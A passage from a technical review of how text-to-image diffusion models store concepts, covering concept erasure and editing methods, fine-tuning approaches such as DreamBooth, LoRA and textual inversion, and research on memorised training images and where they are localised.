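Redirecting the names of up to 100 artists changed the pictures but left their quality about the same. By 500, the edits had also damaged many pictures unrelated to artists. One likely reason is that 1,000 names can't all have independent directions in 768 dimensions. The constraints on the weights are compatible while most names keep their old outputs, but redirecting half of the names creates conflicts. The limit depends on the method, since *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EMCID, a two-stage method that makes over 1,000 changes at once.

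Edits to closely related names also interfere with each other. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to balance the gender or race of people drawn for different professions, they had to work in rounds. Once a profession came within five percentage points of its target, they moved it to the list of concepts to preserve, so that later edits to other professions wouldn't undo the result.

### Editing only the located layers

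LocoEdit changes only the window of cross-attention layers that LocoGen identified, which is two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues report that it removed styles, modified trademarked characters and updated facts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SDXL, though it removed styles less completely in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit was about as good as DiffQuickFix and two fine-tuning methods at removing styles and slightly worse at editing objects, often changing some features of a character instead of replacing it. It was better than DiffQuickFix at updating facts.

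The edits had little effect on CLIP scores for unrelated prompts. On 320 prompts about ordinary objects in ordinary places, the average score was 30.04 for the original model, 29.99 after a style edit and 29.40 after an object edit.

A small edit that works is weak evidence that its location is special. Basu and colleagues compared LocoEdit with an edit of all the cross-attention layers and found the localised edit better for objects and facts, but they support this only with example pictures. Editing the same number of cross-attention layers elsewhere would be a more informative comparison.

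The edits failed on DeepFloyd, producing pictures with no recognisable meaning. Its text encoder, T5, can put important information outside the last token of a name. The researchers expect that editing the vectors of all the tokens would destroy too much other information. Withholding the artist's name from the same layers did remove the style, so a failed edit doesn't show that a researcher chose the wrong layers.

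### Retraining five blocks of PixArt

Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned PixArt-α to remove artists' styles. They generated pictures from neutral prompts such as "a painting", added an artist's name to the captions, and trained the model on the mismatched pairs so that it learned to associate the name with an ordinary painting. They did this for the 30 artists whose styles the model imitated best, training either the whole model or only the five of its 28 blocks where the artist's name contributed most to the image.

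After 200 training steps, the two versions had removed the styles about equally well. Training only five blocks was 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory. It also did less harm to the styles of other artists and to overall picture quality.

The comparison doesn't show that those five blocks store the styles, because Zarei and colleagues don't report a test with five randomly chosen blocks. Training any five blocks would save memory and leave most of the model untouched. In their earlier test, Van Gogh's style disappeared only when about twelve blocks received a neutral prompt. Fine-tuning is a stronger intervention than withholding a name, because the retrained blocks may also counteract what the name still adds in the other blocks. Unlearning a style could therefore require changing far fewer blocks than contribute to it.

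### Does localisation predict where editing works?

The main objection to using edits as evidence of storage comes from language models. Hase and colleagues found that tracing results hardly helped to predict how well an edit to GPT-J would succeed once the edited layer was known. They point out that a successful edit at a located layer doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that this layer has to change, or that editing another layer wouldn't work just as well.

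Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and restoring them from a noisy input, because where a fact is stored might matter more for removing it than for inserting a false one. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone. The result also held for a second dataset, a second model and a different way of locating facts. They tentatively suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

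DiffQuickFix is not a clear counterexample, even though it worked only at the layer that tracing had identified. Tracing picks the first layer of CLIP's encoder for every concept, so always editing that layer would work equally well. Hase and colleagues could test whether tracing predicts edit success better than a fixed choice of layer, because tracing located different facts in different layers of GPT-J. They also warn that comparing averages, as the DiffQuickFix experiment does, can hide the lack of a connection between tracing results and edit success for individual facts.

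A direct test in an image model would need concepts that depend on different parts of the network. PixArt-α would suit this test because the number of blocks a style depends on, and their ranking, vary by artist. Researchers could try to remove each style in three separate runs, retraining its own top five blocks, another artist's top five or five random blocks for the same number of steps. If localisation is useful for editing, each style should disappear most cleanly when its own blocks are retrained. None of the experiments with DiffQuickFix, LocoEdit or PixArt-α made this comparison.

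### Deleting a concept or blocking the way to it

An edit may work best in one place without deleting anything there. DiffQuickFix is the clearest case, because it doesn't change the U-Net. The U-Net's weights still hold whatever they held about Van Gogh's brushstrokes, but putting his name in a prompt no longer retrieves it.

Edits to cross-attention are harder to judge, because the value matrices may contain some visual content. However, all four closed-form methods aim for an output that the old matrix already gave for another phrase. The edit attaches a name to an existing output, and the later layers that turn such outputs into pictures don't change. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a successor to UCE, also erases concepts by substituting others, but it repeats the update several times to obtain a matrix with many zeros.

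*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which an erased concept can disappear. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the knowledge may be intact. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers towards the concept, but the model has become much less likely to produce it. The pictures generated from an ordinary prompt can't show which has happened, because a diffusion model draws something coherent even for a string of random letters. A coherent picture without a dog therefore doesn't show that the model has lost its knowledge of dogs.

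The comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. UCE uses a formula to change only the cross-attention weights, and ESD-x fine-tunes those same weights. Gradient ascent trains the model to become less likely to produce the concept. Task Vector first fine-tunes the U-Net to produce the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concepts in pictures made from ordinary prompts.

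| Method | Erased concept | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All four methods seem to have erased the concept by this measure, but a concept that a model no longer draws on request can often still be recovered. Using several kinds of test, Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE and ESD-x appear to make the model avoid the concept, while gradient ascent comes closer to removing it. Task Vector doesn't fit clearly into either group, since it looked thorough in some tests but not in others.

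The pictures that replaced the concept support the same conclusion. As Lu and colleagues increased the strength of the erasure, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one neighbouring concept, as one would expect if the prompt still steered the model towards the old concept and the model produced the closest image it could. ESD-x gave more varied pictures, closer to those the model makes without a prompt. A consistent substitute isn't a reliable sign for every method, because avoidance can also produce one. UCE, for example, sends every erased artist to whatever replacement the researcher chose.

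The methods that came closer to removing the concept also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The weights used to draw churches may also be used to draw many other things, as expected under superposition, so that removing churches unavoidably harms other concepts. Or the training may have been too aggressive and changed many weights that had little to do with churches. The results don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show where the concept is stored, because gradient ascent and Task Vector don't limit their changes to a small group of weights identified beforehand.

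It is unclear what deleting a style completely would mean. Lu and colleagues ask whether deleting Van Gogh's style from a model should also delete that of Edvard Munch, whose paintings have similar features. If the model uses the same weights for both painters' swirling lines, an edit can't delete everything it has learned about Van Gogh without also changing how it reproduces Munch's style.

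## What fine-tuning changes when a model learns a new concept

Adding a concept is a cleaner experiment than deleting one, because researchers still have the model from before it knew the concept. They train a finished model further on a few new pictures, a procedure called fine-tuning, and subtract the old weights from the new ones:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

The difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning contains everything the extra training changed in them. But researchers have added new subjects by changing all of a denoiser's weights, about 2% of them, or none. The difference therefore shows where one training run stored a concept, though another run could have stored it elsewhere.

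### Teaching a model one dog

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, taught image generators individual subjects, such as someone's own dog. They captioned three to five photographs of the dog "a [V] dog", where [V] is a token that rarely occurs in text. Common words such as "special" worked less well because the model first had to unlearn their usual meaning. The word "dog" lets the model build on what it has already learned about dogs. With the wrong noun or none, training took longer and gave worse results. This suggests that the change to the weights only needs to encode how this dog differs from others.

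Training on so few pictures can make a model gradually forget what other dogs look like. To prevent this, Ruiz and colleagues had the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs, and trained on these as well. For a latent diffusion model, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(\text{a [V] dog}))\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}, t', \tau(\text{a dog}))\big\|^2$$

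Here z comes from the photographs, z′ comes from the generated pictures of ordinary dogs, and λ, which they set to 1, controls how much the generated pictures count. Training took about 1,000 steps, or five minutes. Training all the layers gave the best likeness, but it requires saving a new copy of the network for each subject.

### The layers that change most

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, looked for a smaller set of weights to train. They first fine-tuned all of Stable Diffusion's U-Net on pictures of moongates, which are circular gateways, and measured how much each layer changed relative to its original size:

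$$\Delta_l = \frac{\|\theta'_l - \theta_l\|}{\|\theta_l\|}$$

The cross-attention layers had the largest relative change, although they contain only 5% of the weights. Results were similar for other subjects. A large relative change is weak evidence that a layer stores the concept, because a layer that started with small weights can change by a large fraction without affecting the picture much.

Their method, Custom Diffusion, is a better test. It trains only the key and value matrices in cross-attention and a new word vector for the subject. Averaged over the test subjects, its pictures matched the prompts as well as those from a version that trained the whole U-Net (both scored 0.795) and resembled the reference photographs slightly more (0.775 against 0.748). People preferred the small update in 54% to 55% of comparisons. Kumari and colleagues give its size as 3% of the model's weights,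 or 75 megabytes per concept, compared with 3 gigabytes for DreamBooth. At four bytes each, that is about 19 million parameters for the small update.

The key and value matrices are the only part of the U-Net that receives the text directly, so they are a convenient place to attach a new name. The experiment shows that changing them is enough to teach the model a new dog, but the unchanged layers may still supply most of the dog's appearance. The word vector also contributes, since the average similarity to the photographs fell from 0.774 to 0.733 when Kumari and colleagues kept it fixed.

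The value matrices seem to matter more than the key matrices. *Textual Localization* (2024) reports that the value matrices changed most when researchers fine-tuned cross-attention on six subjects. *ConceptSplit* (2025) trains only the value matrices because changing the keys made the attention maps noisy. These results fit the experiments on face generators, where a new portrait style was easier to learn in the value-output matrices than in the query-key matrices.

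Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones doesn't isolate the new concept completely. When Kumari and colleagues trained a model on moongates without including other captioned photographs, the prompt "photo of a moon" began to produce pictures resembling moongates. *AlignIT* (2024) finds that customisation methods also alter the keys and values of words other than the new one. The difference in the weights includes these side effects, and nothing in it distinguishes them from the changes that encode the new concept.

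### Low-rank updates

Kumari and colleagues found that the changes fine-tuning made to the key and value matrices could be compressed. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, split each resulting matrix into components, and kept only the strongest. This made the files five times smaller with little effect on the pictures.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the update to a small number of components from the start. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method for language models. It freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

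$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n, where r is the rank. A rank-8 update to a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix has 1,280 × 8 = 10,240 numbers in B and 8 × 1,280 = 10,240 in A. The total is 20,480, which is 1.25% of the 1,638,400 numbers in the full matrix.

With a rank of one, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For an input x, the update adds

$$BAx = (a \cdot x)\,b$$

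In a rank-1 update, the row determines how strongly an input triggers the update, and the column determines what the update adds. A closed-form edit of one concept has the same structure, except that a formula, rather than training, sets the two vectors. A rank-8 update combines eight row-column pairs.

LoRA's low rank limits how it can change each weight matrix, but researchers choose which matrices it changes. If they apply LoRA only to the cross-attention layers, the new concept will be stored there, even if the original training stored similar concepts elsewhere.

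### A new word for an unchanged model

Textual inversion leaves all the network's weights as they were. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, added a made-up word to a 1.4-billion-parameter image generator and trained only the vector with which that word enters the text encoder. They started from the vector of an ordinary word such as "cat", used three to five pictures of the subject, and searched for

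$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_v(y))\big\|^2$$

where τ_v(y) is the encoded caption with v in place of the made-up word. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, such a vector has 768 entries and takes up about three kilobytes.

Gal and colleagues compared pictures made with the learned vector to pictures made from written descriptions of up to 30 words. The descriptions captured a subject's most obvious features but missed details such as the colour pattern of a teapot. The learned vector reproduced more of these details, although its pictures could still differ from the original.

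Because the weights didn't change, they must already have been able to produce something close to the teapot. The model lacked only an input that would produce it. The vector may have selected a new combination of shapes, colours and materials learned from other objects, so the particular teapot was not necessarily stored in the weights.

The same ambiguity affects tests of erased concepts. If an optimised prompt makes a model draw parachutes again after an edit meant to erase the concept, the original knowledge may have survived, or the prompt may have led the model to assemble them from other things it can draw.

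Textual inversion reproduces a subject less closely than DreamBooth. Ruiz and colleagues tested both methods with Stable Diffusion on 30 subjects, using DINO to compare the generated pictures with real photographs of the subject. The similarity was 0.569 for textual inversion and 0.668 for DreamBooth, while real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774. People chose DreamBooth's pictures as the better likeness in 68% of cases and textual inversion's in 22%.

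Kumari and colleagues found the opposite order with a CLIP-based measure of similarity to the reference photographs, on which textual inversion scored 0.827 and DreamBooth 0.776. But the pictures from textual inversion matched their prompts much less well (0.670, against 0.781 for DreamBooth). The researchers attribute this to overfitting. A picture that copies a reference photograph will get a high similarity score even if it ignores the prompt's request for a beach.

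Ruiz and colleagues attribute the weaker likeness to limits on what the frozen model can express. Alternatively, the model may be able to draw the subject accurately, but one vector can't specify enough detail. The comparison with DreamBooth doesn't separate these explanations, because DreamBooth both changes the network and adjusts far more numbers.

### Separate blocks for content and style

*Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024) looks for the blocks of SDXL that control a picture's content and style by giving one block at a time a different prompt. Blocks 2 and 4 had the most influence on the object, and block 5 (the style block that Hu counts as the third) had the most influence on its colour, which the researchers used as a stand-in for style. They then trained rank-64 LoRAs in blocks 4 and 5 on a single picture. A user can combine the content update from one picture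 with the style update from another.

Blocks 2 and 4 both controlled content, but updating block 4 preserved finer details of the subject. A block's influence on the object was therefore not enough to predict how well the block could learn a new object. The two updates also had to be trained together to separate content from style.

The separation was incomplete. A content update could lose the subject's colours, and parts of the background could end up in the style update. Later work describes related problems:

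- *UnZipLoRA* (2024) finds the division into two blocks too coarse to recover a subject's appearance without the style of the picture, and uses more blocks. According to the supplement to the published version, *UnZipLoRA* (2025), one block is enough for simple pictures but not for those with fine detail.
- *ConsisLoRA* (2025) reports that a style update trained together with a content update tends to pick up some of the content. It trains the content update first, then freezes it while training the style update.
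- *AnyStyle* (2026) also describes subjects leaking into the style, and trains only one LoRA, in layers suited to style.

Content and style don't need separate blocks. *Customizing Text-to-Image Models with a Single Image Pair* (2024) puts a content update and a style update in the same weight matrices. The rows of one update's A matrix are orthogonal to the rows of the other's, so the two updates respond to different parts of the input. This orthogonality reduced visual artifacts. Two concepts can thus share weights and still be separable, as superposition would suggest.

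### A space of 65,000 faces

A single update doesn't show which of its numbers matter for a person's beard and which for their jaw. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) compared about 65,000 updates in a method called weights2weights. Each update was a rank-1 LoRA, made by fine-tuning a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a different synthetic person. Each person then corresponds to a list of about 100,000 numbers, or one point in a space with that many dimensions.

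The paper describes these as updates to the query and value matrices in cross-attention. Given the layer widths of Stable Diffusion 1.5, those updates would account for only about 50,000 numbers. The stated total fits if the researchers also trained the corresponding matrices in self-attention.

They used principal component analysis to find the 1,000 directions along which the points varied most, and described each person by 1,000 coordinates. Then they trained a linear classifier for each labelled attribute, such as having a beard. The classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, and the direction n at right angles to the boundary gives the edit:

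$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \theta + \alpha\, n$$

The new model draws the same person with a beard in every picture. The researchers used a face-recognition network to measure how similar the edited faces were to the originals for three attributes. The scores were 0.45 for changing gender, 0.45 for making the face chubbier and 0.72 for narrowing the eyes. With Concept Sliders, an earlier way of editing weights, they were 0.33, 0.33 and 0.53. Choosing random coordinates produced models of new people whose faces stayed consistent from picture to picture.

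The space also makes it easier to learn a person from one photograph. Ordinary DreamBooth training with a rank-1 LoRA reached a likeness score of 0.43 from a single photograph and 0.69 from several. Restricting training to the space spanned by the other people's updates raised the single-photograph score to 0.64. Evidently, extra photographs help mostly by providing information about how faces vary in general, which the other 65,000 models had already supplied.

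Some directions are entangled because the attributes occur together. The directions for "male" and "beard", for example, overlapped, but less so as the number of models grew. The method also worked for 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car, so it isn't limited to faces.

In this space, a beard is represented by a direction across all the trained matrices rather than a location in one of them. But the base model could already draw beards, and its weights stayed frozen. The directions describe how to change a person relative to that model, using matrices chosen in advance. They don't show which of the original weights store the appearance of a beard.

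### Training 9 of PixArt's 28 blocks

Zarei and colleagues used their localisation method to choose which blocks to fine-tune. To teach PixArt-α a particular dog, they ranked the model's 28 blocks by how much the class word "dog" added to the image, and ran DreamBooth on only the top nine.

Training only some of the blocks reportedly gave better results than training all of them. Pictures followed prompts such as "a [V] dog in origami style" more closely, and other kinds of dog, such as huskies and golden retrievers, kept more of their own appearance. Overall picture quality, measured by FID on everyday captions, was also better, and training needed less time and memory.

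All three quality measures favour a model that has changed less. Zarei and colleagues measured identity by checking whether related dogs still looked right, but they report no score for how closely the new dog resembled its photographs. An update that learned the dog less accurately could therefore have scored better on every measure. As in their unlearning experiment, they report no comparison with updating the same number of other blocks.

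### Where training puts a concept

The methods differ enormously in how many numbers they use to add a concept.

| Method | What it trains | Numbers trained | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | one word vector | 768 | 3 KB |
| weights2weights | rank-1 LoRAs in attention | 100,000 | 0.4 MB |
| Custom Diffusion | key and value matrices and a word vector | 19 million | 75 MB |
| B-LoRA | rank-64 LoRAs in two SDXL blocks | 56 million | 225 MB |
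| DreamBooth | the whole U-Net | 860 million | 3 GB |

The first two rows are for models the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the file sizes for textual inversion, weights2weights and B-LoRA assume four bytes per number. *SplitFlux* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives B-LoRA's parameter count, which covers both content and style. The largest update has about a million times as many numbers as the smallest, but these figures measure how much freedom each method has to change the model, and are only a loose guide to how much information a concept requires. A later section covers how much information a whole checkpoint can hold.

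Pretraining starts from random weights and has to fit a huge range of concepts into the network together, while fine-tuning starts from a model that can already draw dogs and often stops after a few hundred steps. A small change near the point where the text enters may be the quickest way to lower the loss, even if pretraining spread the model's knowledge of dogs through many other layers.

Yang and colleagues' experiments on FLUX allow a fairly direct comparison between the blocks that control a concept and the blocks that learn a new one. They replaced the prompt in different groups of the model's 57 blocks and checked how often the picture took on the object or colour from the replacement prompt.

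| Blocks with the new prompt | New object appeared | New colour appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

They concluded that blocks 20 to 29 control content and later blocks control style, although colour is only one part of style. They then trained LoRAs on single pictures, giving blocks 20 to 29 a content prompt and the later blocks a style prompt. When they loaded only the updates for blocks 20 to 29, the subject often lost its identity or structure. Adding the updates for blocks 30, 31 and 32 gradually restored the subject but also brought in more of the picture's style.

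Blocks that had no effect on the object in the prompt test had therefore learned part of the new subject. One reason may be that the prompt test only distinguishes one kind of object from another, while recognising a particular character depends on finer details. Another may be that training can change any weights that help lower the loss, whether or not they normally control that kind of content.

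To keep the subject out of the style blocks, Yang and colleagues halved the rank of the updates in blocks 30 and 31 and doubled their scale. Together with a separate change to the content updates, this raised the DINO similarity between the generated subject and its reference from 0.756 to 0.808. In a comparison of four methods using a vision-language model, theirs ranked best at preserving content in 67.5% of cases, against 17.5% for ordinary LoRAs in the same blocks. Both versions used the same original FLUX weights, so where the new subject was stored depended partly on the training setup.

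## Memorised training images and whether the weights contain them

A model that has learned a subject from three photographs sometimes reproduces one of them instead of drawing a new picture of the subject. The same can happen with images from the original training set. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion, given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produces an almost exact copy of one portrait from its training data. To do this, the model must have retained the image, which researchers call memorisation. It only needs to be able to draw a concept when it responds to "A Photograph of Barack Obama" with a recognisable Obama who matches no particular training photograph, an example from the same paper.

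Memorised images are a cleaner test of storage than styles because each can be compared with a specific original. They also matter legally, because if someone can obtain a copyrighted photograph from a file of weights, the file itself may count as a copy.

### Images recovered from Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues count a training image x as extracted if someone who doesn't already have it can obtain a picture x̂ from the model that satisfies

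$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2} \;\le\; 0.15$$

where the sum covers all d colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Obama's picture fails this test because its distance from every training image is large.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" applied the test to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which by the paper's count had 160 million training images. Images that occur many times in the data are far more likely to be copied, so the researchers took the 350,000 most duplicated ones and generated 500 pictures from each caption. A model normally draws something different from each new pattern of noise, so they looked for captions that kept producing the same picture. They found copies of 94 training images among the 175 million pictures. Checking the thousand best candidates by eye raised the total to 109, about one in 3,200 of the images they had tried.

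Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. The search favoured duplicated images, so it can't show how often the model copies others. But when the researchers tried to recover the 10,000 most unusual images in the training set, they recovered none.

Google's Imagen, a larger model with 2 billion parameters, copied more of its training images. Nasr and colleagues recovered 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and 3 of its 500 most unusual ones, which each occurred only once. They attribute this to Imagen's size, longer training and smaller dataset. The figures for duplicated images exaggerate the contrast, because the top 1,000 is a more extreme selection than the top 350,000. Copying was also common in small models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. A million pictures from 16 such models included copies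 of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection.

### Copying in newer models

Later models seem to copy less, though researchers have tested them less thoroughly. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, found no proper cases of memorised images in Stable Diffusion 2 or DeepFloyd, whose makers had removed more duplicates from the training data. But Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, had recovered images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4. Some were partial copies, known as template memorisation, which reproduce most of a training image but vary some parts. A phone case might reappear in the same position and lighting with a new pattern on it. A filter for duplicates may keep hundreds of product photographs that differ only in this way.

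There is little evidence either way for more recent designs. Kim and No (2026) note in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that researchers have not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation.

Autoregressive image models may retain more of their training data than diffusion models. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports recovering 698 training images from VAR-d30, a next-scale model. Its test for whether a given image was in the training set detected 94.57% of training images for autoregressive models and 6.38% for diffusion models, with false alarms held at 1%.

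### When copying begins during training

It is surprising that diffusion models don't copy more, because the training loss is lowest for a model that does nothing else. For n training images x_1 to x_n, the denoiser with the lowest possible loss estimates the clean image as a weighted average of them:

$$\hat{x}(z_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, x_i, \qquad s_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_t - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

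Here z_t is the noisy image, α_t is the training schedule's mixing factor, and the shares s_i add up to one. While the noise is high, many images have similar shares and the estimate is blurry. As the noise falls, the share of the closest training image rises close to one, so the process ends with a copy of that image.

Real training usually stops long before a network reaches this solution. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. In a network with 4 million parameters, picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of images. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 images, that is about 300,000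 steps, so the network draws good new faces for about 200,000 steps before it starts copying. With fewer than about 330 images, copying would begin before picture quality levelled off.

Networks trained on more images took longer to start copying them, even when every step used the whole training set. All the networks had then seen each image equally often after the same number of steps, so seeing each image less often can't fully explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues suggest that networks learn smooth functions first. A smooth function is enough to draw faces in general, but copying requires one that changes sharply between each training image and its neighbours.

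*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also found that the training time before copying begins is proportional to the number of images. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained models with 3 to 201 million parameters on up to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. More images delayed copying, and larger models began to copy sooner. They consider it largely settled that models trained on huge datasets seldom copy because training ends before copying begins. That is an extrapolation from small pictures and small datasets, though it fits what researchers have recovered from large models.

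Duplicated images are the exception, because an image that occurs a hundred times in the dataset counts a hundred times in the loss. The model may therefore learn it about as early as it would if the dataset were a hundredth of the size. This could explain why Stable Diffusion copied a few heavily repeated images but almost none of the others.

It is less clear which of the other images a model copies first. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) used artificial data built from a hierarchy of rules, and found that models reproduced common kinds of example earlier than rare ones and retained small features before whole examples. But the paper counts an example as memorised as soon as it appears among the model's outputs, and a model that had learned only the rules would also produce common examples sooner by chance. Nasr and colleagues chose unusual images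 when testing Imagen, which led them to copies of pictures that occurred only once in the training data.

### The part of the prompt that triggers a copy

Copying of training images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 depends heavily on the end-of-text token and the repeats of it that pad out the prompt's table. Kim and No collected 458 captions that reliably produce copies and blanked out different rows of the table. They compared the results with the model's usual pictures using SSCD, an image network designed to detect copies. A score of 1 means that two pictures are the same, and Kim and No require a score above 0.5 for a copy.

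Keeping only the rows for the caption's own words gave a score of 0.04, and the pictures lost the original's structure. Blanking out those rows and keeping the end token and the padding gave a score of 0.42, slightly below the paper's own threshold, but the pictures kept most of the original's structure.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 pads its prompts with a different token, and exact copying largely disappears. Kim and No take this as support for their explanation, but the support is weak because the developers had also removed more duplicates from the newer model's training data. The explanation also seems to cover only exact copies. In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) found that attention to the end token was far higher for a memorised exact copy than for an ordinary prompt. For partial copies, attention to the end token was no higher than usual,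 and several other tokens stood out.

### Four neurons for one photograph

Hintersdorf and colleagues traced this signal into the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used their method, NeMo, to search for neurons in the value matrices of cross-attention. The search used 500 captions known to trigger exact or partial copies of training images, and covered seven layers in the middle block and the half of the U-Net that shrinks the image. Blocking value layers in the other half had hardly any effect on copying.

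The search relies on the first denoising step. For a memorised caption, the model's first noise estimate points towards much the same picture whatever the starting noise, so similar estimates from different starting points are a sign of copying. For each caption, NeMo proceeds as follows:

1. Compare each neuron's activity with its average on ordinary captions, and switch off those that are more than five standard deviations away.
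2. If the estimates are still too similar, lower the limit in small steps and switch off more neurons, including the most active ones in each layer.
3. Once the similarity is down to an ordinary level, switch the neurons back on, first by layer and then singly, and keep off only those whose return would restore the copying.

A median of 4 neurons remained for exact copies and 21 for partial ones. Switching off the neurons for exact copies lowered the SSCD similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. For 28 captions, switching off a single neuron was enough. Partial copies were often spread over more neurons, and about a third involved 50 or more.

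So few neurons can't contain a photograph. A value neuron produces one number for each token of the prompt. The output matrix multiplies that number by a fixed vector, and the layer adds the result to the image's activations, more strongly in some places than in others. This could cause later layers to produce a particular portrait, but it has far too little detail to specify the portrait's pixels. Two neurons in the first of these layers were involved in 17% of the exact copies. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, so neither can identify a particular picture on its own.

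Hintersdorf and colleagues likewise say that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as its convolutions, carry it out. Switching off neurons in the convolutional layers did not stop the copying, but perhaps only because no small group of those neurons is essential.

### Copies that survive the pruning

If NeMo's neurons only trigger the copying, it should still be possible to generate the image some other way. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with NeMo, tested this by pruning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then searching directly for text vectors that would reproduce a memorised image, instead of using captions. The study also tested Wanda, which prunes individual weights in the MLPs using the same score as *ConceptPrune*. It counted an image as still memorised if at least one of ten pictures had an SSCD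 similarity above 0.7 to the original.

| Model | Treatment | Copied from the caption | Copied from searched vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Before pruning, version 1.4 copied 98% of the images tested when given the captions. Version 2.0 copied all the images tested, but the researchers had kept only clear cases for that version.

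Reproducing an image from a searched input does not by itself show that the weights contain it, because the table of text vectors is large enough to carry much of a picture into the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore ran the same search for images that the model had not memorised, and it reproduced at most 2% of them. A search more than ten times as long could reproduce arbitrary images, so the input can carry a picture, but memorised images were far easier to reproduce. The pruned weights evidently still held most of what the model needed to produce them.

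The researchers go further and argue that memorisation isn't local at all. For one memorised image, they started the search from 100 random points and found 100 different inputs that produced it. These inputs were at least as widely scattered as the starting points. The activations they caused in the first denoising step differed about as much as those for captions of 100 different memorised images. NeMo and Wanda also each selected different weights depending on the input. In most layers, the sets that Wanda chose for two inputs shared less than 60% of their combined members. NeMo's sets agreed better, but partly because NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, which counted as perfect agreement.

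Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the value matrices that NeMo examines receive the text vectors directly. Very different vectors will produce different activations there even if they all later trigger the image through the same weights. Similar variation in the other layers of the U-Net is stronger evidence, but the comparison covers only the first denoising step, when the image has barely begun to form.

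Kowalczuk and colleagues removed the images by fine-tuning the whole U-Net. In each round, they searched for inputs that triggered a copy and trained the model to respond with a similar but different picture. Afterwards, inputs found by searching could reproduce only 2% of the images in version 1.4 and 6% in version 2.0. General picture quality did not suffer, with the FID for version 1.4 falling from 14.44 to 13.61. Training only low-rank (LoRA) updates did not work.

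*Finding DoRI* concludes that removing a memorised image requires changes to the entire model. The experiment shows that such changes are enough, but not that they are necessary, since the researchers don't report fine-tuning only the convolutions or only the MLPs. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. NeMo found a narrow route from a caption to a copy, and *Finding DoRI* found many others to the same copy. Neither identified the weights that turn the signal into the particular face and background in the image.

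Evidence from autoregressive models so far goes only as far as NeMo's did. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) scored individual units by how strongly they were tied to particular training images. In VAR, the high-scoring units were in the early blocks at coarse scales and in deeper blocks at finer scales. In RAR, another autoregressive design, they were in the middle and later blocks. Intervening on these units reduced the number of recoverable images from 672 to 110 in VAR-d30 and from 75 to 26 in RAR-XXL. Searching for other inputs might recover some of the missing images, as it did in Stable Diffusion.

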